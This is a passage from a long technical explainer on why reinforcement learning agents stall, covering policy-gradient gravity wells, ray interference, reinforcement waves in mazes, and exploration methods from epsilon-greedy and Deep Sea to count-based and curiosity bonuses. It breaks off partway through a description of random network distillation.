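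Learning slows when the policy is drawn towards a corner, where it almost always picks a single inferior action. Researchers call this a "gravity well". According to *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022), when the best action's probability is close to zero, a policy gradient step can easily favour an inferior action over the best one. An update based on cross-entropy, the usual loss in supervised learning, did not have this problem in the paper's experiment. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) proposes a deliberately biased estimate of the gradient, which should stay large enough near a corner to get the policy out sooner than the true gradient would.

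*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) weights each term of the policy gradient by a gate that depends on the action's advantage multiplied by its surprisal, which is large for actions the policy rarely takes. A rare action that turns out well therefore counts for more, without any added exploration bonus. For problems with a single state, Mei and Osband prove that a limiting version of the method escapes from near a corner in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. If the best action starts out a million times less likely than the corner action instead of a thousand times, such a bound only doubles, while the wait under the ordinary gradient becomes about a thousand times as long.

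Starting with equal probabilities avoids the worst cases. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that from this start, with K actions, one state and a suitable step size, the best action's probability never falls below 1/K, and regret after t steps is at most 5K²/t. Learning can still be slow when there are many actions. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) proves that in some problems, gradient ascent from an equal start needs a number of steps at least proportional to K to leave a suboptimal region. This agrees with the two-action result that the wait is proportional to the inverse of the starting probability, which here is 1/K.

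### Two tasks that share parameters

The two-action agent is stuck from the beginning, but many agents improve, stall and then improve again. *Ray Interference* explains how this can happen when an agent learns several things at once. (The name comes from a diagram in the paper that looks a little like a ray fish.)

In its smallest example, the agent sees one of two contexts and picks one of two actions. It receives 1 if the action matches the context and 0 otherwise. J1 is the probability of the right action in the first context, J2 is the same for the second, and training aims to maximise their sum, J. The policy has three parameters. θ1 matters only in the first context and θ2 only in the second, while θ3 makes the first action more likely in both. Writing σ for the sigmoid,

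J1 = σ(θ1 + θ3)

J2 = σ(θ2 − θ3)

The two gradients, with one component per parameter, are

∇J1 = J1(1 − J1) × (1, 0, 1)

∇J2 = J2(1 − J2) × (0, 1, −1)

Both tasks use θ3, but they pull it in opposite directions. The cosine of the angle between the two tasks' gradients measures this conflict. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they are opposed. Here it is −1/2 for every setting of the parameters.

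Training follows the sum of the two gradients, which gives

dJ1/dt = 2J1²(1 − J1)² − J1(1 − J1)·J2(1 − J2)

dJ2/dt = 2J2²(1 − J2)² − J1(1 − J1)·J2(1 − J2)

The first term in each line is the two-action equation with D = 1, doubled because two parameters now contribute. The second term is the reduction caused by sharing θ3. J1 falls whenever J2(1 − J2) is more than twice J1(1 − J1), so if performance starts out low on both tasks but is more than about twice as high on one, that task improves while the other gets worse.

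Suppose J1 starts at 0.02 and J2 at 0.1. J2 rises at once, while J1 drops, reaching a minimum of about 0.0004 when the second task is almost fully learned. By then J2(1 − J2) is close to zero, so the second task no longer interferes much, but J1 is about fifty times lower than at the start. From there, J1 takes more than 1,100 time units to reach 0.5. Without the interference term, it would have risen from 0.02 to 0.5 in about 28.

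The points where J1 = 0 and J2 = 1, or J1 = 1 and J2 = 0, are saddle points. A run that passes close to one of them improves, stays on a long plateau at a total of about 1, and then improves again. If both tasks start at the same low level, the run goes straight to the optimum, but such even starts are uncommon. When starting points near zero are spread evenly over all directions, about 59% of them lie in a region where one task suppresses the other.

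Schaul and colleagues also ran simulations that began with a total J of 0.2. They recorded the slowest progress in each run, excluding slow stretches near the start and the optimum. About 20% of on-policy runs crossed a plateau where J rose at a rate of 10⁻⁵ or less. By their formula for the flatness of a plateau, 2J1²(1 − J1)², a slope of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a success probability of about 0.002 on the weaker task. Even a slope of 10⁻⁴ makes learning about ten times slower than when both tasks improve together.

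They then removed the two proposed causes one at a time. Training a separate network for each task eliminated the interference and the very flat plateaus. These plateaus also disappeared when the agent learned from uniformly random actions or from a teacher, even though the tasks still shared a network. In the supervised version, the cosine is still −1/2, but the equations have no saddle points or plateaus. The long stalls therefore occurred only when gradients conflicted and the data depended on the agent's current ability.

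With eight tasks, the agent typically learned about three before the first plateau. After that, most learning curves rose in steps, one new task at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. Schaul and colleagues suggest two reasons. The last task has been suppressed during every earlier stage, so it starts its own stage from a very low level. It also conflicts with all the tasks the network has already learned. An update that improves the new task damages the old ones, the next update repairs them, and only changes that leave the old tasks unaffected last.

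Supervised learning can also produce staircase-shaped learning curves. The paper discusses earlier work by Saxe and colleagues on deep linear networks, which learn the strongest pattern in their data first and then pause before learning the next, much as other networks tend to learn simple solutions before complex ones. Schaul and colleagues don't equate these plateaus with those in reinforcement learning, because poor performance doesn't slow learning in Saxe's networks in the same way.

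### A wave that starts at the goal

Learning can also jump without shared parameters. In *A reinforcement-based mechanism for discontinuous learning* (2022), Gautam Reddy found another mechanism while trying to explain the behaviour of mice. In an experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, twenty mice explored a dark maze whose corridors forked six times. Ten of them were thirsty and could get water at one end point once every 90 seconds. For a while they found the water by wandering. Then the rate at which they took long, direct routes to it rose abruptly, sometimes well after their first drink.

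Reddy's simulated agent stores a value for each action at each junction, which estimates the reward the action leads to and starts at zero. It chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the sum of a fixed exploration bias and this learned value. After each move, the agent shifts the action's value slightly towards the average value of the actions available at the next junction. Only the final move's value shifts towards the reward itself. Any earlier action can therefore gain value only if actions at the next junction already have some.

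Consider the direct path, with its junctions numbered from the goal backwards. Let q(n) be the learned value of continuing towards the goal at junction n, σ(n) the probability of doing so, and μ(n) the average number of times per episode that the agent crosses the junction along this path. On average,

dq(n)/dt = μ(n) × [σ(n − 1)·q(n − 1) − q(n)]

One unit of time is 1/α episodes, where α is the learning rate. The agent learns at a junction only once the next junction has a high value and a high probability of continuing. Value therefore spreads backwards from the goal, in what Reddy calls a reinforcement wave.

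The front of the wave is steep if the agent is initially unlikely to make the right choice at each junction. At the front, the agent goes the right way only occasionally, so the value builds up through a few rare events. When the value outweighs the bias against the right choice, the agent starts to make that choice often and reinforces it rapidly. The wave then moves on to the next junction. If r is the reward and the bias is a negative number ε, the front moves at a speed of

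v = r / (r + e^|ε| − 1)

junctions per time unit. Take r = 12, ε = −4, a learning rate of 0.1 and a path with twenty junctions. At first, the agent continues towards the goal with a probability of about 1.8% at each one. The front needs about 55 episodes per junction, so it takes roughly 1,100 episodes to get back to the start. Until it reaches the last junction, the probability of a direct run from start to goal can't exceed about 2%, however well the agent knows the rest of the path. Most of the learning at that junction then takes place within about ten episodes, and the probability of a direct run eventually passes 99%. The values have been growing throughout, but a record of direct runs shows almost nothing until the end.

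This result depends on several assumptions:

- The goal is the only source of reward, and the agent returns to the start after reaching it.
- The maze resembles a tree, with long dead ends and few competing routes. On a 6-by-6 grid, where many routes are equally good, value spread out in all directions and the learning curve was smooth.
- The agent can tell every corridor apart from the beginning.
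- Its wandering gets it to the goal often enough. If it tends to drift back to the start, the wave stalls and the agent learns almost nothing.

If the agent is likely to go straight to the goal from the start, the wave still moves, but its front widens over time. The same happens when the agent learns values but ignores them when choosing actions, whatever its bias. The steep front therefore arises because learning changes the agent's behaviour, which in turn changes what it learns about. The plateaus in the two-context bandit also disappeared when the data no longer depended on the policy.

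Other learning rules change the speed of learning more than its pattern. An agent that builds a model of the maze and rehearses moves in it behaves like the original agent with a higher learning rate. Eligibility traces, which update several recent actions at once, also speed up the wave, but with r = 12 and ε = −4 they raise its speed from 0.18 to at most 0.21 junctions per time unit.

Reddy simulated the mice using exploration biases estimated from animals that received no water. The simulated agents reproduced the sudden change, and in about half of the runs the transition took fewer than three trials. The theory also predicts that longer direct routes appear later, because the wave takes longer to reach their starting points. If the mice had suddenly understood the layout of the maze, direct routes of every length could have appeared together. In the two mice whose records Reddy presents,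 the jump came later for longer routes. This fits the theory, but two animals are a small sample, and Reddy concludes only that learning directly from reward can't be ruled out. He proposes new experiments with a fixed start and goal, because competing routes in the original maze can obscure the timing.

### How far the small models carry over

The equations above describe agents with a few parameters or a separate value for every situation. A deep network has millions of parameters, and an update for one situation changes its behaviour in many others. Some evidence suggests that similar effects occur in deep networks, but most of it comes from simple tasks.

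Schaul and colleagues replaced the three-parameter policy with neural networks of various depths and widths, still on a bandit task, and the dynamics stayed qualitatively the same. They hypothesize that plateaus in Atari games may come from conflicting skills, such as eating pellets, avoiding ghosts and eating ghosts in *Ms. Pac-Man*. They also note that some agents trained on many tasks show no visible plateaus, possibly because the skills help each other or because standard techniques introduced for other reasons already reduce the problem.

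Their paper describes how to test the explanation in a larger system. If the component skills are known, researchers can record whether progress on one skill stalls while another improves, and train a separate network for each skill on the same fixed data. If only the total score is available, they can change the network's size or structure, or make the training data depend less on the current policy. Plateaus that disappear under these changes probably came from ray interference. The paper reports no such test on a full game.

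Gravity wells also appear in larger problems. *Sampling Through the Lens of Sequential Decision Making* (2022) cites earlier observations of them in a four-room maze and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and reports a similar effect in information retrieval and clustering. In all these settings, the effect depended heavily on the starting parameters. Mei and Osband trained a shared network on a version of MNIST in which the agent learns from rewards for its guesses. Their method recovered from bad starting points faster than the ordinary policy gradient, although their theory has a counterexample when actions share parameters. Neither MNIST nor the original bandits involve long sequences of decisions.

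Reddy expects the wave to appear in continuous environments too, but gives only preliminary results. A deep network has to learn to recognise places while it learns their value, and Reddy's analysis applies only if it learns to recognise them much faster. Shared parameters could also spread value to distant junctions before the wave reaches them, making the jump less sharp.

### A stall that more training did not end

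In all three models, learning eventually reaches the better strategy. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes deep networks that settled on a poor strategy and stayed with it, in a task where a good answer was already known.

In one study, reinforcement learning agents adjusted a genetic algorithm while it ran. The algorithm was solving OneMax, a standard problem in which a program searches for a hidden string of n bits and receives only the number of correct bits in each candidate. In every step, it creates λ altered copies of its best candidate and then λ recombinations, which requires about 2λ evaluations. The agent receives the current score f, the number of correct bits, and chooses λ from the powers of 2 up to n. Earlier theoretical work had shown that λ = √(n/(n − f)) is a good rule. For n = 100, λ is about 1.4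 when half the bits are correct and 10 when only one is wrong. The agent's reward at each step was the improvement in the score minus the number of evaluations.

Nguyen and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, with ten runs of 500,000 steps for each problem size from 50 to 300. One used PPO, the policy gradient method from hide-and-seek. The other used DDQN, which learns the value of each action, usually takes the one with the highest value, and can reuse old experience. Both tended to improve early and then get stuck with policies that mostly chose λ = 1. At n = 300, the best DDQN policies needed about 37% more evaluations than the theoretical rule rounded to the same available values of λ.

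Dividing the reward by n helped DDQN find good policies, but DDQN didn't keep them. At n = 100, about 29% of the policies tested throughout training performed about as well as the rounded rule, but only 9% of those tested in the last quarter did. The authors call this stagnation, and it differs from a plateau because performance gets worse with further training.

Several obvious remedies failed. Raising DDQN's share of random actions from 20% to as much as 50% hardly changed how its policy developed. With a bonus for randomness, PPO tried more varied policies but didn't settle on a good one. Extending PPO's training to 2 million steps didn't help, and with the scaled reward its performance gradually declined until it was stuck again. An automated search over PPO's settings took about a week and made training steadier, but didn't improve the policies for larger problems.

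Nguyen and colleagues identify two causes. The first is too little exploration. A small λ saves evaluations immediately, while the benefit of a larger one comes later, when the search finishes sooner. Subtracting a constant from every reward helped DDQN because it made the network's initial estimates too optimistic, so untried actions looked better than tried ones. With a constant of 3 at n = 100, the best policies needed about 5.4 evaluations per bit, compared with 6.4 for the original reward and 5.9 for the rounded rule.

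The second cause is discounting. With γ = 0.99, the agent effectively plans about 100 steps ahead, but even a good policy needs around 150 steps at n = 100. Each step at λ = 1 uses about two evaluations, so the discounted total for continuing at λ = 1 forever is only about 200 evaluations. The agent therefore has little incentive to finish. Removing the discount reduced the evaluations DDQN needed at n = 100 from 6.4 to 5.5 per bit, without changing how often it acted at random.

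Either change alone was enough for DDQN to beat the rounded rule at n = 100, so the experiments don't establish that exploration and discounting were independent causes. An agent that undervalues finishing early is also less likely to try larger values of λ. Combining the two changes made learning less stable than subtracting the constant alone.

The two-action equation may explain why longer training didn't help. It predicts an eventual escape only if D is positive. If discounting makes the action with the higher immediate reward look better than it is, D becomes negative in the objective the agent optimises, and further training lowers the probability of the better action. Discounting can't fully explain PPO's failure, because without it PPO beat the rounded rule at n = 50 but still needed about 10% more evaluations than the rule at n = 200. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining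 difficulty to the variance of the returns, which grew sharply when they removed the discount. Standard ways of reducing the variance did not solve the problem.

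## How far does random exploration get?

Nguyen and colleagues' DDQN agents stayed stuck even when half of their actions were random. Random behaviour is still the most common way for an agent to explore, because it is easy to add and requires no knowledge of the task. An agent can take random actions now and then, earn a bonus for keeping its policy random, or train with random changes to its parameters. These methods are undirected, meaning that they don't steer the agent towards anything it has yet to learn, so it has to find the better strategy by chance.

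### Occasional random actions

Agents that learn the value of each action usually choose the one with the highest estimate, known as the greedy action. An epsilon-greedy agent chooses the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all available actions. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it takes the action with the lower estimate 5% of the time.

Suppose such an agent prefers turning back at every decision in the corridor. It goes on with probability 0.05 each time, so it reaches the far end in about one in 3.2 million episodes (0.05⁵). Setting ε to 1 would raise this to one in 32, but the agent would then make no use of what it had learned. Even at ε = 0.1, an agent that knows the way would complete the five-decision corridor in only 77% of episodes, and a forty-decision corridor in 13%. Many training programs therefore start with a high ε and lower it over time,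 which helps only if the agent finds the reward before ε falls too far.

Isolated random actions are also a poor way to test anything that takes several steps. *Behavioral Differences in Mode-Switching Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, an ICLR blog post, compares them to waking up at night, turning a bicycle's handlebars twice and going back to bed. The post builds on *When Should Agents Explore?*, a 2022 Google DeepMind paper in which agents that explored in longer stretches did better on seven Atari games. In the post's experiments on ten Atari games, agents that explored this way earned about 95% of their reward while exploiting, compared with 90% for agents that took single random actions throughout the game. But when agents explored in longer stretches, their games also ended more often just after they explored.

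The simplest version repeats one random action for several steps. In the corridor, the agent then needs one lucky choice instead of five, as long as the same action moves it forward at every decision.

### A bonus for staying random

An entropy bonus counteracts the usual loss of randomness in a policy gradient agent by rewarding it for staying uncertain. The entropy of a policy in state s is

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) · ln π(a|s)

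summed over the actions. It is zero when the policy always picks the same action and greatest when all actions are equally likely. The agent then maximises the expected discounted sum of

r + τ·H(s)

instead of r alone, where τ sets the weight of the bonus.

In the earlier problem with two actions, where the better one pays D more and the agent picks it with probability p, the slope with respect to θ becomes

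p(1 − p) × [D + τ·ln((1 − p)/p)]

With D = 1, p = 0.001 and τ = 0.1, the bracket grows only from 1 to 1.69, and the small factor p(1 − p), which causes the plateau, remains. The bonus therefore does little for an agent whose policy is already nearly deterministic, but it can keep the policy from becoming so. If an action currently looks worse by 1, the policy settles on taking it with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/τ)), which is about 0.00005 for τ = 0.1 and 0.12 for τ = 0.5. A large τ preserves useful exploration, but it makes the agent take bad actions just as often as promising ones that only look equally bad.

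Ahmed and colleagues avoided this problem in their small grid by reducing the bonus during training. The share of starting points that led to the worse corner fell from about 25% to zero. The bonus must have helped by changing the surface that the agent was climbing rather than by collecting better data, since they computed the gradient exactly. The worse corner was a local optimum of the ordinary return, but many of the directions they sampled there improved the return with the bonus included.

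They then studied three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and varied the randomness by setting the standard deviation σ of the policy's actions. In Hopper and Walker2d, policies with more randomness learned faster and finished with 2 to 8 times the reward of policies trained at σ = 0.1, even though the final policies were tested without randomness. The best learning rate at σ = 1 was ten times the best at σ = 0.1, apparently because the curvature of the surface fluctuated less. For one poor Hopper policy, about 85% of the sampled directions curved downwards without randomness. At σ = 1, almost all of that curvature was too small to distinguish from sampling noise, and the return rose steadily along a straight line to a better policy.

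Some other pairs of policies had no such path between them. In HalfCheetah, randomness barely affected the surface, and every setting ended with a similar reward. Ahmed and colleagues used only five random seeds per setting, so small differences mean little, but the robots differed greatly. These differences are also hard to predict, because the three simulations have similar mechanics.

### Noise in the parameters

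An agent can also add random noise to the parameters of its policy. It draws the noise once and acts with the altered network for a whole episode, so it responds consistently whenever it meets the same situation. A single change to the parameters can affect many decisions.

How much this helps depends on how the network is built. An example is the agent that goes on with probability 0.05 at each of the five decisions, with noise of standard deviation 2 added to the scores behind those probabilities. If each decision has its own parameter and its own noise, the agent reaches the end about once in 23,000 episodes. If one parameter controls all five decisions, a single large draw raises the probability of going on at all of them, and the agent reaches the end about once in 64 episodes.

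Evolution strategies, which POET used to train its walkers, rely on such noise throughout training. Because the method compares complete episodes, it doesn't have to work out which action earned the reward. But if none of the altered policies reaches a reward, they all score the same, and comparing them doesn't show how to improve the policy. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* points out that searching among whole policies can work well when the set of plausible policies is small, but the set is usually exponentially large.

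### Why the cost grows exponentially

If success requires k correct decisions in a row and the agent makes each one correctly with probability p, it needs (1/p)^k attempts on average. For twenty binary choices at even odds, that is 2²⁰, or about a million attempts, and each further choice doubles the number. If the agent has learned to prefer the wrong action and picks the right one only 5% of the time, each further choice multiplies the number of attempts by 20. An attempt that fails at the twentieth choice earns no more reward than one that fails at the first.

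This exponential growth depends on mistakes being final. Suppose that turning back in the corridor moved the agent back by one decision instead of ending the episode. An agent equally likely to advance or turn back would then get through forty decisions in 1,640 steps on average, because the time would grow with the square of the corridor's length. An agent that prefers turning back would lose most of this benefit, because it would drift towards the start and the time would grow exponentially again.

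### Deep Sea

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* introduces a test called Deep Sea, in which the agent can't recover from a mistake. The agent starts in the top left cell of an N × N grid, and every step takes it one row down and one column to the left or right. A chest in the bottom right cell contains either treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal probability. The agent can reach it only by going right on all N steps, and each of these steps gives a reward of −0.01/N. Until the agent has opened the chest, the rewards therefore discourage it from going right. Which of the two actions means "right" varies from cell to cell, so repeating one action doesn't help.

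An agent that acts at random opens the chest about once in 2^N episodes, or once in a million for N = 20. An agent that explores only for immediate information can do even worse. Once it knows what each action does in the first cell, moving right from that cell lowers its reward and reveals nothing new, so it may never open the chest.

An optimistic agent assumes the chest holds treasure until it finds out otherwise. It goes right wherever it knows how, learns the correct action in at least one more cell per episode, and finishes within N episodes. This is deep exploration, in which the agent accepts several unrewarding steps to reach a place where it can learn something.

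Optimistic estimates are hard to compute in large environments, so the paper proposes random ones. Before each episode, the agent draws one hypothesis, such as "the chest holds treasure", with the probability it currently assigns to that hypothesis. It then acts as if the hypothesis were true until the episode ends. This method, Thompson sampling, should solve Deep Sea within about 2N episodes, because the agent acts as if the treasure exists in half of them. If the agent instead drew a new hypothesis at every step, it would head for the chest on only half of its steps, and its chance of arriving would fall back to about one in 2^N.

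### Bootstrapped value functions

In Deep Sea, it is easy to list the hypotheses. In an Atari game it isn't, so Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, represented them by several competing estimates of the value of each action. They started from DQN, a deep network that learns these values from stored experience, and changed it as follows:

1. Give the network K output branches, or "heads", each with its own random starting parameters and its own value estimates.
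2. Before each episode, pick one head at random and follow its greedy actions until the episode ends.
3. Store every step in memory, with a random mask that determines which heads will train on it. This imitates the bootstrap, a statistical method that measures uncertainty by repeating an estimate on random samples of the data.
4. Train each head towards the reward received plus its own discounted estimate of what follows.

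Each head learns from its own estimates, so an overestimate can spread backwards. If one head overestimates the value of an untried action far along a chain, training raises that head's values for the earlier steps too. When the agent next picks this head, it follows those steps to the untried action and tests the estimate.

Osband and colleagues tested bootstrapped DQN on a chain of N states with a small reward at the near end and a large one at the far end. By their estimate, any method without deep exploration needs at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average, which is about 524,000 for N = 30. They gave each agent 2,000 episodes. Bootstrapped DQN's learning time increased only moderately as the chain grew. Two other agents used the same network but didn't explore effectively. One switched heads at every step, and the other followed a majority vote of the heads. The benefit therefore came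 from committing to one head, since having several didn't help on its own.

On 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN with ten heads reached human performance about 30% faster on average than DQN, with broadly similar peak scores. The improvement is much smaller than on the chain. Osband and colleagues suggest this is because many Atari games always have small rewards on the way to the best strategy, so random actions work fairly well. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames, while DQN received no reward in 200 million. But bootstrapped DQN failed to learn properly from this success, so it did not escape the plateau.

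The heads worked just as well when all of them trained on all the data, so their variety must come largely from their different starting parameters, and training can erase it. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the agent never receives a reward, every head may learn to predict zero everywhere. They add a random network to each head and never train it. The trainable part learns to cancel it out where the agent has data. Elsewhere, the random part still influences the prediction, so some heads still predict rewards in places the agent hasn't visited.

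*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) used this method as a baseline on a version of Deep Sea with N = 20. With twenty heads, it needed about 5,200 episodes, roughly 200 times fewer than random choice would need to reach the chest even once. An agent designed for Deep Sea, which always moves right when it has learned which action does so, needs only 10.5 episodes on average.

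Related experiments in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* went up to N = 50, where random action would take about 10¹⁵ episodes. Learning time grew roughly with the square of N. That result used features designed to let the agent represent the correct values exactly. Corrupting the features enough hurt performance, especially when there were few of them. The agent benefits from committing to a hypothesis only if some of its hypotheses are close to the truth.

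### Is scale enough?

Fast simulators make some previously hopeless searches practical. The table shows how long random action takes on average to get a sequence of binary choices right for the first time, at one million steps a second:

| Choices in a row | Average attempts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 21 seconds |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 9 hours |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 years |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 1,800 years |

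A simulator a thousand times as fast extends the reach by only about ten choices. Running a million copies in parallel adds about twenty.

Speed helps far more where the agent can correct its mistakes, as in an ordinary maze. Suppose the agent picks one of four directions at random at each step and stays put when it hits a wall. If the maze has 1,000 open cells, no loops and an exit 200 steps away, the agent needs at most about 800,000 steps on average to find the exit. At a million steps a second, that takes less than a second, provided the episode doesn't end too early. The agent must then learn from the few successes it gets.

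*PufferLib 3.0* is PufferAI's own account of training at such speeds. PufferLib is an open-source set of fast environments and training tools. One environment generates mazes of any size, with a reward only at the end. The agent sees an area of 11 by 11 tiles, and a network with two million parameters trains at over a million steps a second. PufferAI replaced Adam, a standard optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes), with a newer one, Muon. At first this made little difference, but when the developers searched systematically for good training settings, they saw what they call an immediate "step-change in capabilities".

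That claim concerns the training system in general. PufferAI publishes no success rates for the mazes, and the release changed several other things at once. The new version also trains more often on stretches of experience with surprising outcomes, which PufferAI says can be a massive improvement when rewards are sparse. PufferAI, which also sells support for the software, reports that the new version solves problems the previous one couldn't solve in 200 runs with different settings. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025), the peer-reviewed paper on the previous version, covers the system's speed but not these later changes.

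Suarez describes a small test, "Password", that separates two requirements for random exploration. The agent must guess a fixed binary string. Its policy has to stay random until it hits the right string, then learn the string from only a few successes. Running faster gives the agent more guesses, but it doesn't keep the policy from settling too early or help it learn from a rare success.

Other recent work leaves largely open how much scale helps when rewards are sparse. *Efficiency of Parallel and Restart Exploration Strategies in Model Free Stochastic Simulations* (2025) notes a lack of quantitative evidence that parallel simulation improves exploration, and studies the question with simplified mathematical models. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) analyses only dense rewards, which give the agent frequent feedback. It adds that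 collecting more experience before each update has the same effect as running more environments, which may be why larger batches mattered in hide-and-seek.

When researchers varied the reward, methods without directed exploration sometimes failed completely. *SOMBRL* (2025) compared two types of agent that learn a model of their environment. One pursues only the expected reward, and the other also favours actions whose outcomes are uncertain. As the reward became sparser, the first got worse and eventually failed, in simulation and on real hardware, while the second still learned the task. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), agents with one type of memory network and no exploration bonus reached the target score in none of ten runs on two tasks with sparse rewards, but in all ten on a third. A sparse reward is therefore not always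 difficult to learn from, because the chance of reaching it by accident matters more than how often the environment gives a reward.

### When poor tuning looks like a local optimum

If PufferAI's account is right, some agents that appeared to be stuck needed better settings, not a new task or a new way to explore. With the settings found for the game *Breakout*, agents solved it about 30% faster, and the same settings worked in nearly every other environment in the collection. Previously, the developers had run about 200 experiments to tune each one separately.

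A bad setting can flatten a learning curve in two ways. The learning rate and the optimiser don't change any policy's return, but they affect which policies training passes through and how quickly. The discount factor changes the objective. PufferAI's beginner's guide suggests γ of about 0.97 for *Pong*, where the agent needs to look only about 30 frames ahead. In a maze with the exit 200 steps away, the same value would reduce a final reward of 1 to about 0.002 at the start, compared with 0.82 for γ = 0.999. Even an agent that regularly found the exit would learn very little at the start of the maze, and the plateau would look like a failure of exploration.

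Poor tuning also makes it hard to compare exploration methods. The guide criticizes researchers for reporting 20% improvements from new algorithms when the settings alone can make a threefold difference. Suarez estimates that an accurate comparison often takes hundreds or thousands of experiments. If a new exploration method is carefully tuned and the random baseline isn't, the baseline may plateau because of its settings.

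But tuning can't remove every plateau, as Nguyen and colleagues found with PPO. In a Deep Sea with fifty rows, a better learning rate doesn't help an agent that acts at random and has never reached the chest.

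## What do rewards for novelty and surprise add?

An agent that explores at random gets nothing for reaching a place it has never seen, so it has no reason to go back there. An intrinsic reward supplies one. A program computes this reward from the agent's own experience, for example from how often it has visited a state or how badly it predicted an observation, and adds it to the task reward. At each step, the agent then learns from

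r = e + β·i

where e is the task reward, i is the intrinsic reward and β sets its weight. The rest of the learning loop stays the same, but the returns now include a payment for what the agent met on the way.

### A bonus in the corridor

In the corridor with five decisions, an agent that goes on at the first decision can enter four intermediate cells before the far end. If entering each of them pays a bonus b, the expected return becomes

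J = (1 − p1) + b·p1·(1 + p2 + p2·p3 + p2·p3·p4) + 10·p1·p2·p3·p4·p5

With every p at 0.5, the bracket is 1.875, and the derivative with respect to p1 changes from −0.375 to −0.375 + 1.875b. Any b above 0.2 therefore makes the agent go on more often. If every p starts at 0.3, where the agent without a bonus settled at a return of 1, b has to exceed about 0.65. The bonus also raises p2, p3 and p4, since going on at each of those decisions leads to another cell that gives a bonus. It doesn't reward going on at the fifth decision, but it makes the agent reach that decision more often.

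A bonus added late works slowly. Once p1 has fallen to 0.003, a large enough b still reverses the direction of learning, but the agent hardly responds at first because the slope of a softmax policy contains the factor p1(1 − p1), which is then only about 0.003.

A bonus that disappears too early may achieve nothing. Suppose it vanishes when p2, p3 and p4 have reached 0.9 but p5 is only 0.1. The derivative for p1 drops to −1 + 10 × 0.0729 = −0.27, and the agent goes back to turning round at the first decision. If the agent has never reached the far end, the estimated derivative is −1, because every trip down the corridor appears only to lose it the reward for turning back. The bonus has to last until the product of p2, p3, p4 and p5 exceeds 0.1.

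### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on N(s), the number of times the agent has visited a state:

i = 1/√N(s)

A count-based novelty bonus is an extra reward for reaching a state. It is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited that state, so it shrinks with each return. The bonus uses the square root because the agent's uncertainty about the state's rewards and transitions shrinks at the same rate. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that bonuses shrinking as fast as 1/N can't guarantee near-optimal learning, because they encourage too little exploration.

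If every p in the corridor stays at 0.5, β is 1 and N is the average number of visits to each cell, the 1/√N bonus keeps the derivative for p1 positive for roughly 90 episodes. By then, the chance that the agent has still not reached the far end is about 6%. With a 1/N bonus, the derivative turns negative after roughly 20 episodes, when that chance is still above 50%.

In the forty-decision corridor, the far reward doesn't help the agent learn at first, but a count bonus rewards it for every new cell. The agent can therefore learn the early decisions, reach later cells more often and learn those decisions in turn, without having to make forty correct choices in a row by chance. With β = 10, and if every decision stays at even odds, the bonus outweighs the certain reward of 1 for a little over 2,000 episodes. The agent has to learn to reach later cells within that time.

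Counting fails in a video game, where the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice. Bellemare and colleagues infer a count from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each screen on the basis of earlier ones. Let ρ be the probability of a screen just before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability just after. If the model simply kept counts, one more sighting would change this probability from N/n to (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count

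N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one sighting of a screen doubles its probability from 1% to 2%, N̂ is about 1. If the probability rises only from 1% to 1.01%, N̂ is about 99, so the screen counts as familiar. The bonus in the main experiments was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01).

In a test on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero on the first crossing. It then grew with the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time, but it stayed well below the true count.

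### Paying for prediction errors

Another way to detect novelty is to train a network on the agent's experience and reward the agent wherever the network is wrong. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, do this in three steps:

1. One network condenses each screen s into a list of features φ(s). It learns to do so by guessing, from the features of two successive screens, which action the agent took between them.
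2. A second network predicts the features of the next screen from the current features and the action.
3. After the agent has acted, it receives a reward proportional to the squared error of that prediction, with η as a scaling factor:

i = (η/2) × ‖predicted φ(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The predictor learns from the same experience, so outcomes that the agent has seen many times gradually stop paying.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in VizDoom, a simulated 3D maze of nine rooms with a single reward of 1 for finding a vest. A policy gradient agent called A3C never learned to find the vest from a fixed start 270 steps away, while the same agent with the curiosity reward succeeded in every run. From 350 steps away, the curious agent reached a perfect score in 66% of runs and plain A3C in none. Each comparison used only three runs, so 66% presumably means two of them. When the researchers replaced the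 curiosity reward with random numbers, no agent reached the vest, so the improvement came from what the curiosity reward measured rather than from simply adding a varying reward.

Random network distillation (RND), which also served as a baseline in hide-and-seek, needs no prediction of the future. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give each new observation to two networks. The target network f has random parameters that never change. The predictor g learns to copy its output, and the agent's reward is the remaining error:

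i = ‖g(s′) − f(s′)‖²

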